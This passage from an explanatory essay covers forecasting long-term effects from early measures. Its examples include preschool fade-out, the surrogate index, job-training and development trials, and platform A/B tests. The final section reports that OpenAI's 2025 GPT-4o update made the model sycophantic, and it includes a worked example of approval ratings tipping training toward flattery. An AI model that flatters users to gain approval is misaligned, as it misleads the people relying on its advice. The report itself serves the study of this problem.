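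Petrilli also criticised the way the review counted agreement. The review treated two results as matching only if they had the same direction and the same statistical significance. Suppose a programme improves both scores and graduation, but the study is small and has a 50% chance of detecting each effect. If the chance errors are unrelated, half of such studies will detect one effect but not the other, and their results will seem to disagree even though the programme improves both. Counting matches therefore can't show how well scores predict attainment. A better test would compare the sizes of the effects and allow for noise, as medical statisticians do when they assess trial-level surrogacy.

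Graduation is also an imperfect outcome. A school can raise its graduation rate by lowering its standards, and Petrilli cites research in which stricter grading helped some pupils learn more but led others to drop out. He ended the series by calling the evidence ambiguous. Like the review, he worried that officials might close a voucher programme because of its early scores, before its benefits had appeared.

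He also objected to applying findings about whole programmes to single schools, which officials usually have to judge. The Texas results suggest that scores are somewhat useful for judging them, at least for spotting schools that do badly.

### How typical are these cases?

Perry, STAR and Tennessee are famous partly because their results were surprising. But Watts and colleagues found that fade-out is ordinary, and they also tried to forecast it. Such a forecast would show, for example, which of two programmes that each end with an effect of 0.30 SD will have the longer-lasting effect. Researchers have proposed many features that might predict this, including the children's age and the programme's length, but the ones Watts and colleagues tested explained only a small part of the differences in persistence.

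In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues analysed 86 trials with more than 56,000 children. They found that academic gains faded, and so did gains in social and emotional skills, which many researchers had hoped would last. The programmes with the largest initial effects lost the most. Some of those effects were probably large because of luck or because the teaching closely matched the test, and gains of either kind would not last.

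The best summary of adult outcomes is the other review by Hart and colleagues, which covers 497 effects. The average effect was about 0.04 SD, roughly the size that the effects on children's skills had already faded to. Programmes with larger early effects tended to have larger adult effects, but Hart and colleagues describe the correspondence as "not very strong".

That average suggests that some effects that seem to vanish and then return may have been small but present all along. A trial needs about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 SD. Most trials are far smaller, so they will usually find nothing at age ten even if the effect is still there. A small trial that does find an effect in adulthood will tend to overestimate its size.

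Evidence on modern preschools remains mixed. A 2024 *Science* article by Burchinal and colleagues reviewed four rigorous evaluations of public programmes and found positive, negative and null long-run results. García and Heckman replied in *Unsettled Science on Longer-run Effects of Early Education* (2024), defending the evidence from Perry and from the Abecedarian Project, a similar but more intensive programme. Both programmes were costly, though, and each enrolled fewer than 60 children.

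A programme's effects in adulthood may not hold for children who attend it later. Deming (2009) compared siblings and found that those who had attended Head Start, the US government's preschool programme, did better as adults, although their early lead on tests had faded. Pages and colleagues followed the same families for longer and found that the benefit shrank, and that most effects were negative among children who had attended more recently. Zhong (2026), in *Do State-Funded Pre-K Programs Improve Long-Run Outcomes?*, found that access to public preschool in Texas raised earnings at age 27 by about 4%, but only in districts that took three-year-olds as well as four-year-olds.

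### Why effects fade and sometimes return

In 2017 the psychologist Drew Bailey and three colleagues argued that a programme has lasting effects only if it teaches skills that meet three conditions. Teaching must be able to improve the skill, later success must depend on it, and children must be unlikely to learn it soon without the programme. The alphabet fails the last condition, because nearly all children learn it in kindergarten. Durkin and colleagues suspect that preschools concentrate too much on such limited skills and too little on open-ended ones like vocabulary and reasoning.

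The evidence so far is against the plausible idea that gains in open-ended skills last longer than gains in limited ones. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, found no sign of this over the following six to twelve months. If anything, gains in limited skills lasted slightly better. Almost all the measures were of reading and language, so the result may not apply to mathematics.

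Adults may also respond to a programme's success. *On the Mechanisms of Intervention Effect Fade-Out* (Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in what parents and schools invest in the treated children as a possible cause of fade-out. A teacher might spend less time with a child who already reads well and more with a classmate who doesn't. The measured effect would then fade because other children were benefiting, and a comparison of test scores would understate the programme's benefit.

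Researchers disagree about whether good schools build on the gains from early programmes or help children who didn't attend catch up faster. In Tennessee, preschool had a positive effect on third-grade scores among the 12% of children who later had both better schools and better teachers. Those children were not randomly assigned to their schools and teachers, so family differences may explain part of the result.

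Some of the effects that return could come from skills the tests don't measure, as they seem to in Project STAR. A brief advantage could also matter because it comes at the right moment. Preschool in Boston made teenagers less likely to spend time in juvenile detention and 8.5 percentage points more likely to take the SAT, a college entrance exam. Staying out of detention or taking the SAT could change what happens to someone at 18 without making them better at mathematics. An evaluator of an AI tutor could also record such events, for example whether a pupil signs up for the next mathematics course.

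## Forecasting long-term effects from several early measures, 2016–2025

An evaluator who records quiz scores, ratings and course sign-ups for an AI tutor must decide how much weight to give each. If a new tutor improves one measure and worsens another, the evaluator's decision may depend entirely on those weights. Since 2016, a group of economists has developed a way to estimate the weights from past data on people whose long-term outcomes are already known. They call the resulting forecast a *surrogate index*. The final, journal version of *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

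### How the forecast works

The method needs two groups of people. One group takes part in a randomised trial of the new intervention, and the evaluator has only their early measures. The other group appears in past records, which contain the same early measures and the true outcome but needn't show who received any treatment. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the past records, fit a model that predicts the true outcome from the early measures and from background facts such as age.
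2. Use the model to predict a true outcome for everyone in the trial.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

Write S for the early measures, X for the background facts and Y for the true outcome. The index is the average outcome of past people with the same early measures and background:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

If the model adds up weighted measures, the last two steps give the same result as multiplying the trial's effect on each measure by that measure's weight and adding the results.

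Suppose a company has records of past pupils who rated a tutor from 1 to 5, took an unaided quiz and later sat a final exam. In these (invented) records, each extra point of satisfaction goes with 6 more exam points among pupils with equal quiz scores. Each extra quiz point goes with 0.3 more exam points among equally satisfied pupils. In a trial, a new tutor raises satisfaction by 0.5 and lowers quiz scores by 4 points:

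forecast = 6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3.0 − 1.2 = +1.8

The company would expect the new tutor to raise exam scores by 1.8 points. But the 6 comes from comparing different pupils, and much of it may reflect how keen they were. Suppose that making a pupil one point more satisfied really adds only 1 exam point, and that the weight on the quiz is right:

true effect = 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7

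The new tutor lowers exam scores. The company could avoid the error by measuring how keen pupils were before they met the tutor and adding that measure to the model. The weight on satisfaction should then move closer to 1.

### What has to be true

The forecast equals the true effect if three assumptions hold. The first is that the trial assigns the treatment at random, or at least that the background facts capture any differences between the groups. Otherwise the forecast effect will include differences that existed before the treatment.

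The whole long-term effect must also pass through the early measures, which is Prentice's condition applied to all the measures together. Athey and colleagues give the example of an education programme that raises wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. An index based only on mathematics would miss the other two paths and forecast too small a gain. If the missing path does harm, the forecast is too optimistic. For example, if pupils with the same quiz score and satisfaction end up two exam points lower with the new tutor than without it, the forecast can be up to two points too high.

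Hidden common causes, such as keenness, violate the same assumption. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), they lead the index to overestimate long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one attempt to extend the method to such cases.

In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie describes a subtler failure, based on his work on a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. In an invented example, 30 of 100 women would work at age 24 anyway, 20 would work only with the subsidy and 50 wouldn't work at all. In the example's past records, 80% of women who worked at 24 also work at 30, compared with 10% of the others. The subsidy puts 20 more women in work, so the index forecasts 20 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 14 more in work at 30. But the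 past records describe women who found work without a subsidy. If the 20 stop working when the subsidy ends, the true effect at 30 could be zero.

McKenzie would trust an index more if it included measures as varied as hours worked, attitudes to work and mental health, and several rounds of data, some collected after the treatment ended. For an AI tutor, that would mean testing pupils again after they stop using it.

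Some measures predict an outcome well because they are results of it. Economists sometimes train a model to estimate people's living standards from satellite images, then use its estimates in place of a survey. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) shows that this can even get the sign of an effect wrong, because a programme may change what appears in the images as well as how people live. A programme that hands out metal roofs could make a village look richer than it is. An evaluator who estimates pupils' understanding from their chat messages runs a similar risk if the new tutor changes how pupils write.

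The remaining assumption, comparability, is that people with the same early measures and background have the same average outcome in the trial as in the past records. McKenzie gives the doubtful case of an evaluator who uses Mexican records to estimate the link between early and later employment for a training programme in Guatemala.

Some differences between the trial pupils and past pupils don't bias the comparison between tutors. If all the trial pupils score five points higher on the exam than past pupils with the same early measures, the predictions for both tutors are five points too low, but the difference between them is still right. But if each quiz point adds 0.6 exam points for the new pupils instead of 0.3, the four-point drop on the quiz lowers their exam scores by 2.4 points, while the index predicts a drop of only 1.2. The bias is small when the treatment barely changes the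 early measures, because the wrong weight then multiplies a small number.

Past records also reflect what happened to people after the early measurement. Suppose schools used to move pupils with high quiz scores into advanced classes, which then raised their exam scores. The weight given to the quiz would include the benefit of those classes, and the index would predict that benefit even for pupils who never get a place. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that an index tends to exaggerate effects when early success led to further investment in the past. It proposes removing the effect of the later investments from the past data before fitting the model.

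An evaluator can't check the second and third assumptions with these two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the true outcome. If the assumptions fail, step 3 still gives the treatment's effect on a weighted summary of the early measures. That may be more useful than a list of separate results, but it's no longer a forecast of the true outcome.

### Job training in California

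Athey and colleagues needed a trial whose late results were already known to test the method, so they used a trial of Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside county, staff urged participants to take any job they could get, and entry to the programme was random. Over the next nine years, the average employment rate was 6.4 percentage points higher among the 4,405 people in the programme than among the 1,040 in the control group.

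The researchers then pretended not to know this, and kept only the early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments for Riverside. Their past records came from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had been in the programme there. The table shows forecasts of the nine-year effect on employment, in percentage points, next to the effect measured so far.

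| Quarters of early data | Effect so far | Forecast from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index was within half a point of the true effect of 6.4 points. The effect measured so far, which Sigerson and colleagues call an *autosurrogate* (the short-run version of the same metric), was almost twice the true effect, because the programme's early effect later shrank. The index allowed for this decline because many people in the other counties who worked early on had later stopped. From the same six quarters, the index forecast an earnings effect of $239 per quarter, close to the true $249.

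The index also seemed to give a more precise estimate than waiting nine years for the true outcome. Someone may lose a job in year seven because a factory closes, which adds noise to the true outcome but not to a prediction made in year two. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in the standard error, and its results table shows a larger one for employment, from 1.2 points to 0.6. Both figures cover only chance errors, so a precise forecast can still be wrong if the assumptions fail.

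Because the late results were available, the researchers could check the assumptions. With one quarter of data, people in the programme still worked 5.2 points more over the nine years than controls with the same early record, so that quarter clearly didn't capture the whole effect. With six quarters, the unexplained difference was only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The comparability assumption didn't hold, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early record. But a uniform gap like this affects both groups in the trial equally, which may be why the forecast was still good.

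Two things make this success less impressive. First, the true outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, including the six that the index used. Those six quarters account for about 30% of the total effect (6 × 11.7 out of 36 × 6.4), so the index had to forecast only the rest. When the outcome is an exam at the end of next year, none of it has been observed at the time of the forecast. Second, the researchers already knew the true outcome when they judged six quarters to be enough. An evaluator in 1990 who stopped after three quarters would have forecast an effect of 4.2, compared with the true effect of 6.4.

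The forecast also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the researchers drop the assumption that the six quarters carry the whole effect, the same data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched known long-term results, so that a new job-training programme could use one of them.

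The journal version also corrects a mistake in an earlier draft's formulas for the best precision that any such method can achieve and for an estimator designed to reach it. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) had already corrected the mistake, which did not affect the three steps above. By the time the journal version appeared, other researchers had used these methods to forecast how free tuition affects college completion and how a monitoring technology affects farmers' revenue in Paraguay, and Twitter had applied them to changes in its platform.

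### Nine trials with known results

One success in job training is weak evidence that the index works in other fields. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested it on nine randomised trials in developing countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants to small businesses in Sri Lanka, psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan and deworming pills for Kenyan schoolchildren. For each trial, the researchers fitted the prediction model on the control group, used earlier surveys to forecast both groups' long-term outcomes, and compared the forecast effect with the actual effect.

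The true effects averaged 0.105 SD, and the forecasts were too low by about 0.05 SD, roughly half the average true effect. The table shows the average error for several ways of building the index and how much the error varied from case to case, both in SD of the true outcome.

| What went into the index | Average error | Variation in the error |
|---|---|---|
| The single best early measure | −0.059 | 0.093 |
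| All early measures | −0.049 | 0.093 |
| Early measures chosen by an algorithm | −0.050 | 0.089 |
| The same algorithm, with background facts | −0.064 | 0.110 |

Combining many measures helped only slightly, even though the method's main appeal is that several measures can cover more of the paths to the outcome. Bernard and colleagues think the surveys still missed some paths. For example, deworming might raise adult income through social skills as well as schooling, and an index that includes only schooling would miss part of the gain.

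Less convincingly, they also blame the prediction models, whose forecasts for individuals were much closer to the average than the real outcomes were. Such forecasts don't by themselves bias a comparison of group averages. Pupils who score 60 on a quiz may get anything from 50 to 70 in the exam, for example, but predicting 60 for all of them is right on average. The comparison is biased when the early measures capture the relevant skill poorly, because the model then gives that skill too little weight.

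Adding background facts made the forecasts worse, although it should have reduced the bias. Two errors had probably been cancelling out. Children from richer families are more likely to attend both high school and university, so a model that leaves out wealth overstates how much high school attendance matters. The same mistake gave satisfaction a weight of 6 in the tutor example. In these trials, the overstatement happened to offset part of the effect that the index was missing. Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on errors to cancel out.

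The model forecast the treatment's effect no more accurately when it predicted individual outcomes well. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and the errors in the forecast effects were about as large at the top of that range as at the bottom. A model can predict exam scores very well from things a tutor doesn't change, such as last year's marks, but such a model can't be used to estimate the tutor's effect. Forecasts tended to be worse for more distant outcomes and more complicated programmes, but with only nine trials these patterns could be due to chance.

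The algorithm often chose an earlier measurement of the outcome itself, such as income after four years to predict income after nine. It also chose steps that people must take to reach the outcome. In a Colombian trial of cash payments to pupils' families, the best predictors of going to university included high school enrolment and taking the school-leaving exam. When a trial tested several treatments, the algorithm tended to choose the same measures for each, which suggests that an index can sometimes be reused. An earlier measurement of the outcome can still mislead. In Uganda, cash grants for young people had clear effects after two and four years, but most of these had disappeared by year nine because the control group had caught up.

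Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefit, but this holds only on average. If the errors in the table follow a bell curve, a forecast is too high in almost three cases out of ten. Because the index tends to forecast effects too close to zero, it would also make a harmful programme look less harmful. Researchers usually pay for long follow-ups when a programme has shown strong early effects, so the nine trials may be easier to forecast than most.

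Two other conditions also helped the forecast. The model was trained on people in the same trial, which left little doubt about comparability, and the early measures were mostly facts such as income and school enrolment. By contrast, the Texas forecast of earnings from mathematics scores took its weights from other data and may have been too high for the No Excuses schools. An index built on satisfaction ratings could also overestimate long-term effects.

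### Using an experiment to correct past data

Sometimes past records show who received the treatment, but it wasn't assigned at random. School districts, for example, know which pupils were in small classes and which later graduated. A simple comparison would mislead if schools put struggling pupils in small classes. *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025) uses the early results of an experiment to measure that bias and remove it.

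With invented numbers, suppose that in a district's records pupils in small classes score 2 points lower on a test than other pupils, while an experiment shows that small classes raise scores by 3 points. Without small classes, those pupils would have scored 5 points lower than the others, so they must have been weaker to begin with. Suppose also that each point of this initial difference goes with a graduation rate one percentage point lower. The weaker start then explains a 5-point gap in graduation. If the records show a gap of only 4 points, small classes must have raised graduation by 1 point:

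corrected effect = −4 − (−5) = +1

A simple analysis of district records suggested that small classes lower test scores, the opposite of what Project STAR had found. Adjusting for the pupil characteristics in the records made no difference. After the correction, the records showed the same effect on test scores as the experiment, as the method is designed to ensure. The new result was that cutting class sizes by a quarter raised the graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points.

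This method can work even if small classes improve graduation in ways that test scores don't reflect, so it avoids the assumption that most often undermines the surrogate index. It instead assumes that whatever made the groups different affects the true outcome only to the extent that it shows up in the early one, which the economists call *latent unconfoundedness*. If schools also gave small classes to pupils with trouble at home, and that trouble led them to drop out without first lowering their scores, the correction would miss it. *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of drivers whose household expenses affect how long they stay in the job, regardless of their early results.

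*What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) proposes preparing for this problem by using the short experiment to measure in detail the trait that leads people to choose the treatment and also shapes their later lives. For a tutor, this might mean a careful questionnaire on motivation, which a school's records would lack. Combined with measures found in both the experiment and the records, this detailed measurement can make up for what the records leave out.

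The correction requires people who have used the product long enough for their true outcome to be observed. A company could apply it to a tutor that some schools adopted three years ago. For a tutor that nobody has used yet, the company would have only the surrogate index, whose weights come from pupils who learned in some other way.

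## What online platforms learned from year-long experiments, 2012–2026

Online platforms such as Netflix, Google and Facebook can compare early results with later ones far more often than schools or hospitals can. They run randomised trials called *A/B tests*, which show a changed version of a product to randomly chosen users and the existing version to others. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year, according to an August 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues that draws on experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most tests end within weeks, but at least seven platforms have run tests of individual changes for three months or longer, and a few tests have lasted more than a year. These longer tests provide some evidence on whether the early results were right.

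The paper's standard example is a change to a ranking algorithm, the program that decides which posts or videos a user sees first. After a week, the company knows how the change affected clicks, likes and return visits, but it wants to know how many people will use the platform every day in six months.

### Why early results are usually right

The simplest forecast uses an autosurrogate, the short-run version of the long-run metric the company cares about. If a change raises daily use by 1% in the first week, the company expects a 1% rise after six months too, or 2% if effects in earlier long tests typically doubled. The experts broadly agreed that this method is often hard to improve on. They also thought that early and late effects usually have the same sign, so a change that looks good after a week seldom turns out to be harmful.

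The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of 1,098 altered versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used each user's first 14 days to forecast that user's daily average over 63 days, then compared each version's forecast effect with its measured effect. The two effects led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) about 95% of the time. No version that would have been launched on the basis of the forecast did significant harm over the 63 days.

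However, about 79% of the versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The forecasts showed no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions, about 7.5 points more than the 63-day results did, so the conclusions can have agreed at most about 92.5% of the time.

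The forecast was worse at finding improvements. It would have identified 65 out of every 100 versions with a significant benefit at 63 days. Netflix would also have launched about 17 versions whose measured benefit was not significant. Zhang and colleagues still favor the shorter test. Netflix would need about 1.5 times as many tests (1 / 0.65) to make up for the missed improvements, but cutting each test from two months to two weeks leaves room for up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the existing ones.

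*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a change, and found none. It also explains that developers often think they see such a reversal coming because early figures are noisy. In one example, both groups had the same product, yet the measured effect started below zero and climbed for four days, as if users were warming to a new feature. The early figures were noise that shrank as more data arrived.

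Kohavi and colleagues therefore saw little value in continuing a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Stopping such tests saves time, but a company that does so will rarely discover a change that starts badly and turns out well.

Changes in size are much more common than changes in sign. When Pinterest tested badges, the number of daily users first rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Effects can also build up slowly. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows the kind of curve that Google found in its advertising tests, then

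effect on day t = final effect × (1 − 0.5^(t/30))

After a week, the effect has reached only about 15% of its final size. The autosurrogate would have the right sign, but a company weighing the gain against a cost could easily make the wrong choice.

### When the sign changed

The experts said reversals are more likely when a platform changes the quality or relevance of its content, tries aggressively to make money from game players, or changes prices. Most of the published examples concern quality.

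| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | People spent less time on Facebook | After a year, they spent more |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | After a month, posts seen rose by about 0.4% | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, viewing fell by 0.5% | After three months, viewing was higher |
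| Bing deliberately worsened its search results | People put more effort into each search task | They came back less often |

The second row describes a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that a company keeps off a change for a long time to measure its late effects. Facebook's ranking normally includes terms that push down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. The holdout group's ranking had fewer of these terms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group was more active by most measures after a month, but that its activity later fell. A company that decided after a month would have concluded that the terms reduced activity, and might have removed them for everyone. The evidence comes from an internal document and a later book, and the paper doesn't give the size of the fall.

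Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had already learned by accident that poor results can look like success. A bug in one experiment gave people very bad search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the ads looked better by comparison. Bing's executives judged progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so both of their main measures improved. Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

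searches per month = users per month × visits per user × searches per visit

A better search engine should bring people back more often but let them finish each task with fewer searches, so Bing made visits per user a key part of how it judged experiments. A test that deliberately made search results worse supported that choice. Users worked harder to complete the same tasks, gradually lost confidence and returned less often (Song, Shi and Fu, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, 2013).

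Harm from a bad product can continue after the product is fixed or replaced. After another bug at Bing, Microsoft kept comparing the affected users with the other group once both had normal results again, and the affected users had not fully recovered three months later. An evaluator could test the same way whether a bad tutor has lasting effects, by giving all pupils the same tutor afterwards and continuing to compare the two groups.

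Google found a similar delay with advertising. More ads bring in more money at first, but people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this "ads blindness" and presents a model that predicts it from early measures, including the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they link to. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. The researchers concluded that showing fewer ads could be neutral or even good for business in the long run. This is better evidence that an early loss can disappear than that it always becomes a gain.

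Users in these examples had come to trust a service or use it out of habit, and their experience took time to change that. Price tests can mislead for a different reason. Airbnb guests book some nights months ahead and others at the last minute. A price change that makes people book earlier can look like a success because the extra early bookings show up in the test before the loss of the later bookings they replaced.

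### Twenty-one months of radio advertisements

The internet radio service Pandora ran an unusually long and large test from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from almost 35 million listeners. Nine randomly chosen groups, each with 1% of Pandora's listeners, heard different numbers of ads, and a control group of 10% heard the usual number. In practice, the group averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

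By the final month, the group with the most ads was listening 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest was listening 1.8% more. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew for more than a year before it stabilised, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. More than 80% of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped altogether. Measuring only listening time per day of use would have missed most of the effect.

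How long a company must wait also depends on which outcome it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, as it had in the earlier experiment, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

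Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have learned the same thing without an experiment. They applied several standard methods to data from listeners in the control group, who had heard different numbers of ads for reasons unrelated to the test.

| Method | Change in listening per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
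| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand in different cities and age groups | −11.5% |
| Following the same listeners over time | −6.6% |

(The last figure covers only people who were already active before the experiment, for whom the randomised estimate was −2.3%.) Adjusting for more differences between listeners made the observational estimate worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad, so people who listen for many hours run out of ads and hear fewer per hour. In the records, it looks as if having fewer ads made them listen more.

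In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the share of people who paid for the ad-free version by about 0.14 percentage points. The ordinary records had suggested the opposite, that more ads would lead fewer people to subscribe.

### Learning a surrogate from experiments

The Pandora result suggests that hidden common causes, such as free time, can distort the weights of any surrogate index built from ordinary records. Sigerson's experts therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments whenever they had enough of them. The Pandora evidence is indirect, though, because Goli and colleagues studied how ads affect listening and did not test an index.

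Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, used 123 past Netflix tests to compare the metric that Netflix was using to make decisions with a new one that combined several early measures. They estimated how much the company's main long-term measure would have gained if Netflix had based its decisions on each metric. The estimated gain was larger for the new metric, and Netflix adopted it.

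Noise can make an early metric look like a better or worse surrogate for a late outcome than it is. Analysts can assess a surrogate by plotting each experiment's late effect against its early effect, as medical statisticians do for trial-level surrogacy, but both effects usually come from the same users. If chance puts slightly more keen viewers in the treated group, that group will watch more in the first week and probably also in the sixth month, even if the change being tested did nothing. When the true effects are small, these chance differences can create a strong correlation between early and late results. An analyst can demonstrate this by shuffling users into imaginary treated and control groups. The measured early and late effects are still correlated, although no real effects exist.

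One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Chance variation in one half is largely unrelated to chance variation in the other, so the false correlation disappears.

A company also needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and few companies have enough. The long experiments they do have are not typical, because teams usually stop a test early if it shows a very large gain or loss. They stop the obviously bad ones soonest, so there is less evidence on how well a surrogate predicts harm.

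Most of the experts also thought that a surrogate works only for changes similar to those already tested. One gave an example in which past changes that increased activity on day 7 also increased it on day 60. If a team then sent everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 would rise, but that would no longer be a reason to expect more activity on day 60.

Surrogates learned from ordinary records can still lead to good decisions. Two organisations reported that theirs agreed closely with the long-term results of experiments, and one of the two Netflix models that Zhang and colleagues tested was trained only on users' behaviour before each experiment. A forecast that doubled every effect would still show which of two versions was better, but it would be a poor guide to whether the improvement was worth its cost.

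### How far this reassures an AI evaluator

The platforms' experience would be most useful to an AI company that wants to know whether people will still be using its assistant in two months. It should be less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether pupils will pass an exam next year. Netflix's "long-term" result was an average over 63 days that included the 14 days used for the forecast, so 22% of the period had already passed when the forecast was made. The outcome forecast for Californian job training also included the period used to make the forecast.

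For exam results, the autosurrogate would be an early test without AI help, rather than a star rating. Even an early test can be misleading about later results. Students who reread a passage were ahead after five minutes but behind after two days, and the Tennessee preschool children were also ahead on early tests and behind on later ones.

Most platform tests make small changes to a mature product. The experts warned that autosurrogates may perform poorly for a new product or a radical change to an old one, and an AI tutor could be either. The exceptions also resemble decisions AI companies make. An update that makes an assistant flatter its users more, or give complete answers more readily, changes the quality of what people get. Nobody has shown that such updates cause reversals as often as changes to content quality do, but an evaluator shouldn't assume the low overall rate applies to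 them.

That overall rate is uncertain. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, and the experts' agreement rests partly on private experience. Even if only 1% of tests reversed, a company that ran 10,000 a year would have 100 reversals, and they might be concentrated among its most important decisions about quality and prices.

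Short tests also over-represent a platform's most active users and leave out anyone who doesn't visit during the test. A short test of an AI tutor, for example, might miss pupils who rarely ask for help until just before an exam.

### Continued use and what people want

The most important limit is the choice of outcome. Platforms mostly want to know whether people will return or bring in revenue, and even a longer test of these outcomes can miss whether the product is good for users. In a 2018 randomised experiment, researchers paid some US Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Their well-being improved, although they knew less about the news. A platform that measured only continued use would have counted their absence as a loss.

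Platforms have occasionally measured well-being, but changes to ranking rarely affect it enough to detect. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the typical effect is below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to study a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Averages over all users could still hide effects on smaller groups. For example, videos about dieting may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

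The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that platforms should aim for users' considered preferences, meaning what people want after thinking about it. A person may click on every celebrity story and still wish to see fewer of them. The institute recommends learning these preferences from settings that users choose themselves, or from surveys if few people use the settings. If a company doesn't have settings or survey answers for everyone, it can use the ones it has to predict what other users would say.

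There is some evidence that using predicted survey answers in ranking can help. In a 15-day test, Facebook predicted which political posts users would call worth their time and used the predictions in its ranking, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. But the predictions can be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predicted and actual survey answers was typically about 0.2. The wording of the survey also matters, because people rate almost everything four or five out of five if the question sets a low bar.

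The institute considers users' own settings the most robust evidence, but settings depend heavily on the default. Only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when Meta gave them the option, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. An AI tutor with a "hints only" setting would probably have the same problem, so low use of the setting wouldn't show that pupils wanted full answers.

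As a check, the institute suggests that outside researchers ask users whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control over it. An AI company could support similar surveys and compare regret among users randomly assigned to different versions of its assistant. High regret would be a warning even if ratings and daily use were rising. Low regret would be harder to interpret, because Tutor A's pupils, like the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study, wouldn't know how they would have done otherwise.

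## AI advice: approval now and well-being weeks later, 2025–2026

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI says the user tests it had relied on compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how people use the model. A flattering assistant can do well on all of these. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

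The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check during training. An invented example shows how adding user ratings could do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and thumbs-up for 20%, the honest answer wins:

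honest = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4

flattering = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

With weights of 60% and 40%, the totals become 6.8 and 7.2, so training now favours flattery.

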